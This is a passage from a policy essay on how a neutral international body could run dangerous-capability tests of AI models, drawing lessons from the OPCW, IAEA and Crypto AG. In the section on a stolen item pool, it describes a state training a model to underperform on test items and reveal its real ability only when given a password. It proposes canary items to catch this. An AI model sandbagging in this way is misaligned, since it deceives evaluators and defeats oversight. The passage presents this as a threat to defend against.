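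An official channel for dissent might have kept the argument internal. A custodian could let any member of a test team write a short dissent, have colleagues answer it in the same document, and send both to the two governments with the test result. Henderson himself asked, in a statement that the United Nations (2020) circulated, for scientists and engineers to settle the question. The risk is that a government would order its specialists to dissent from every unwelcome finding. The custodian could limit this by allowing dissents only on listed technical points, such as the grading of a particular answer, so that specialists would have to sign claims that others could check.

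### Iran's charges against the IAEA

On 31 May 2025, the IAEA sent its members a long report on Iran's past undeclared nuclear work, including the uranium traces at the three sites. On 12 June its Board of Governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

Iranian officials accused the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, of writing a biased report that gave Israel a pretext. Iranian media also published what they described as captured Israeli documents, which supposedly showed that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists. No outside body appears to have authenticated the documents. In its May report, the agency accused Iran of collecting and analysing highly confidential IAEA papers.

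Grossi answered that the report contained little new and that nobody could seriously believe it had started a war. He also said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. Iran's foreign ministry replied that he should have said so earlier. The May report had already stated that the agency had no credible indications of a current, organised weapons programme, but few people outside the agency noticed that sentence among its many findings on past work. Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July, and the inspectors left within days.

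Better drafting might have weakened the charge that the agency had hidden a point in Iran's favour, though it would not have stopped the Israeli attack. A custodian could put the limits of its finding in the same sentence as the finding, for instance by writing that a model scored in the "just above" band on a biology test and that the score does not show whether its owner has a weapons programme. Governments would find it harder to quote the finding without its limits, but the warning would be weaker when the danger is real.

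### The weak points of an AI custodian

A custodian would depend on the companies it tests for access to their models and often for advice on running them, whereas the OPCW can buy its instruments from many suppliers. A developer that disliked a result could become slow to answer questions about the next model, and with only 30 days before release, a week of slow answers would do real harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly held back new models even from Britain's institute. A custodian would therefore need each government to guarantee access to its own companies' models, which the US government would find hard to promise while its domestic testing remains voluntary.

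A custodian's staff may also depend on the companies' goodwill. The companies pay several times what test engineers earn, and some engineers will hope to work there next. An engineer with that hope may stop trying prompts a little early, and nobody could prove it.

The AI tools that staff use are a less obvious weak point. Programmers now write much of their code with AI models. If the custodian used a commercial model to write its grading software, it would send drafts to a company it tests. A question writer who asked a chatbot to check a difficult question would reveal it to the chatbot's developer. The custodian could ban outside tools and run open-weight models on its own isolated machines. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so American officials might worry that the models would insert flaws into the custodian's software. Using weaker tools or having people review every line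 of code would slow the work.

Item writers who return to national programmes will remember more than the items they have read, so retiring those items solves only part of the problem. A chemist who has spent three years testing Chinese models knows which prompts worked, which topics the custodian considered most dangerous and how its experts reason about them. American officials would want to know all of this. Separate item pools for American and Chinese models would at least prevent returning staff from helping their own developers to cheat. Third-country staff who later took jobs in American or Chinese laboratories would still be a risk.

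### What a thief could do with the item pool

If the Russians had broken into the OPCW's network, they might have learned which laboratories analysed the Salisbury samples. This would have been embarrassing, and perhaps dangerous for the scientists. An AI custodian's pool of test items would be worth much more, because a developer could train a model on it.

A thief could use stolen test questions to train a model to pass, but a state submitting its own model would have more reason to train it to fail. If the whole pool were stolen, the custodian could not detect this by comparing results on old and new questions until it had written new ones. The state could also train the model to fail on anything resembling the stolen questions and to show its real ability only when given a password.

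Anyone who obtained the pool could also use it to train a model in the skills the test is meant to detect. Developers train models by having them attempt hard questions and rewarding good answers, which they judge with answer keys and grading guides. A thousand items is a small training set, but there may be no better one outside government. A criminal group with an open-weight model could use it as easily as a state could.

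The custodian might never learn of a theft, so it should plant false items in the pool. Some would be harmless questions about things that do not exist, each with an invented four-digit answer. If 20 of the 1,000 items in a pool were of this kind, a test that drew 200 items at random would include about four. A model that had not been exposed to the leaked items would have one chance in 10,000 of guessing each answer, so a single correct answer would be strong evidence of a leak. Easy questions would help catch a model trained to fail. If a strong model missed several that every comparable model answered, its developer had probably seen them. The custodian could also put different false items in each copy of the pool, so that a correct answer would show which copy had leaked.

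Careful thieves would look for these traps and remove them, and an expert could easily spot questions about invented things. The traps would work better against a hurried developer that fed the whole file into training. They would also take up a small part of every run. A custodian that found a leak would have to discard the pool and rely on proxies until specialists had written another, which could take a year or more.

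### What the defences cost

The organisations' own checks exposed none of the three secret operations. Officials talked to newspapers about UNSCOM, somebody leaked the history of Crypto AG, and Rodchenkov left his laboratory and spoke to reporters. A custodian should expect its own checks to miss such operations too, and should protect staff who report wrongdoing, even though some will be mistaken and a few will be acting for their governments.

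Equal staffing keeps one country from controlling the work. UNSCOM's antennas would have been much harder to hide if an engineer from another country had worked beside every American technician. The main drawback of equal staffing is delay, since each side can slow down anything it dislikes by not turning up. It also doesn't protect against a host or supplier that both sides wrongly trust.

Rotating staff makes long-term capture harder, because an intelligence service has to recruit again every time someone leaves. It also means writing more test items. Suppose six specialists in a field have each written a sixth of a pool of 1,000 items, and the custodian retires a specialist's items when that person leaves. Each departure would then require about 167 new items, on top of the roughly 33 a month the field already needs to replace the ones it uses up.

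| Length of each specialist's term | One specialist leaves every | Extra items needed a month | Increase in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 months | 28 | 83% |
| 5 years | 10 months | 17 | 50% |
| 10 years | 20 months | 8 | 25% |

Three-year terms would nearly double the writing. Ten-year terms for specialists are cheaper but leave a recruited spy in place for longer. A single term of about seven years seems a fair compromise for the director.

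Publishing its methods would have helped the OPCW over Douma, because outsiders could have judged its reasoning as well as its conclusion. A custodian can publish its grading rules, its statistical methods and the source code of the software that runs a test. It should not publish its best prompts, because they would help people get dangerous answers out of a model and show developers what to train against. Critics will therefore always be able to object, correctly, that the important part is secret.

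Outside auditors who rely on briefings find only what they are shown. The Swiss oversight committee received several briefings in 1994 on the police inquiry into Crypto AG and examined cryptology specifically in 2007 and 2009, but the intelligence service never told it who owned the company. The committee made progress in 2020 because it could demand files and question former officials. A custodian's auditors would need similar powers, including the right to open any room or machine without notice. Each auditor who can read test items is another person who might leak them, so most audits should cover only logs, keys, accounts and hardware, and a few cleared auditors should check the rest.

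Repeated runs by rival teams are the best protection for the result itself. If an American team and a Chinese team each tested the same model inside the enclave, neither could lower the score without the other noticing. A second engineering team of 20 would add about €10 million to a yearly budget of €25–35 million. A bigger problem is that each team would have to hide its elicitation methods from the other or accept that the other will learn them. The American government might prefer to send a mediocre team, which would defeat the purpose.

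The right to withdraw makes it easier for a government to join, since it knows it can leave if somebody captures the custodian. It also lets any member threaten to leave over an unwelcome finding. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and a custodian could require six months and forbid withdrawal between the submission of a model and the report on it. Iran's law took 20 days after the Board's vote, so a government in a crisis may ignore such rules. They would be more useful in ordinary disputes, when a state has to consider how leaving would look. The agreement should also require the custodian to erase a departing state's sealed items and any copies of its models, so that the state has nothing left to bargain over.

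### The case for an openly partisan body

Crypto AG's Swiss label made a dishonest supplier look harmless. Its customers would have been much more careful with a cipher machine from the CIA. One could conclude that an openly partisan tester whose work the other side can check is safer than a neutral one that everybody trusts. Britain was not neutral about the Salisbury poisoning, but its finding held up because the OPCW could repeat the analysis.

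For AI tests, this would mean an American office that tests Chinese models and a Chinese office that tests American ones. Neither would claim to be impartial. Each would run its test items in an enclave, and the other side would inspect the software, choose the controls and repeat the run with its own team. There would be no director for a funder to remove and no single pool of items to steal. ABACC's inspections work partly on this principle.

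The argument is strongest where both sides can check something completely, such as by confirming a model's fingerprint, rebuilding the software from its source code or recalculating a score. It is weaker on the matters that cause most disputes, because the Chinese side can't check whether an American item is fair, or whether the grader marked a hazardous answer correctly, without reading the item or the answer. Partisan offices would also send the results straight to two intelligence communities.

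The neutral body could be much smaller than a full custodian if rival teams ran the tests and checked each other's software. Perhaps a dozen people from third countries would read the disputed items, grade the hazardous answers and keep the logs. The body would have a small budget for a funder to threaten and few machines to bug. But its staff would see both countries' most sensitive material, which would make them obvious recruitment targets for any intelligence service interested in it.
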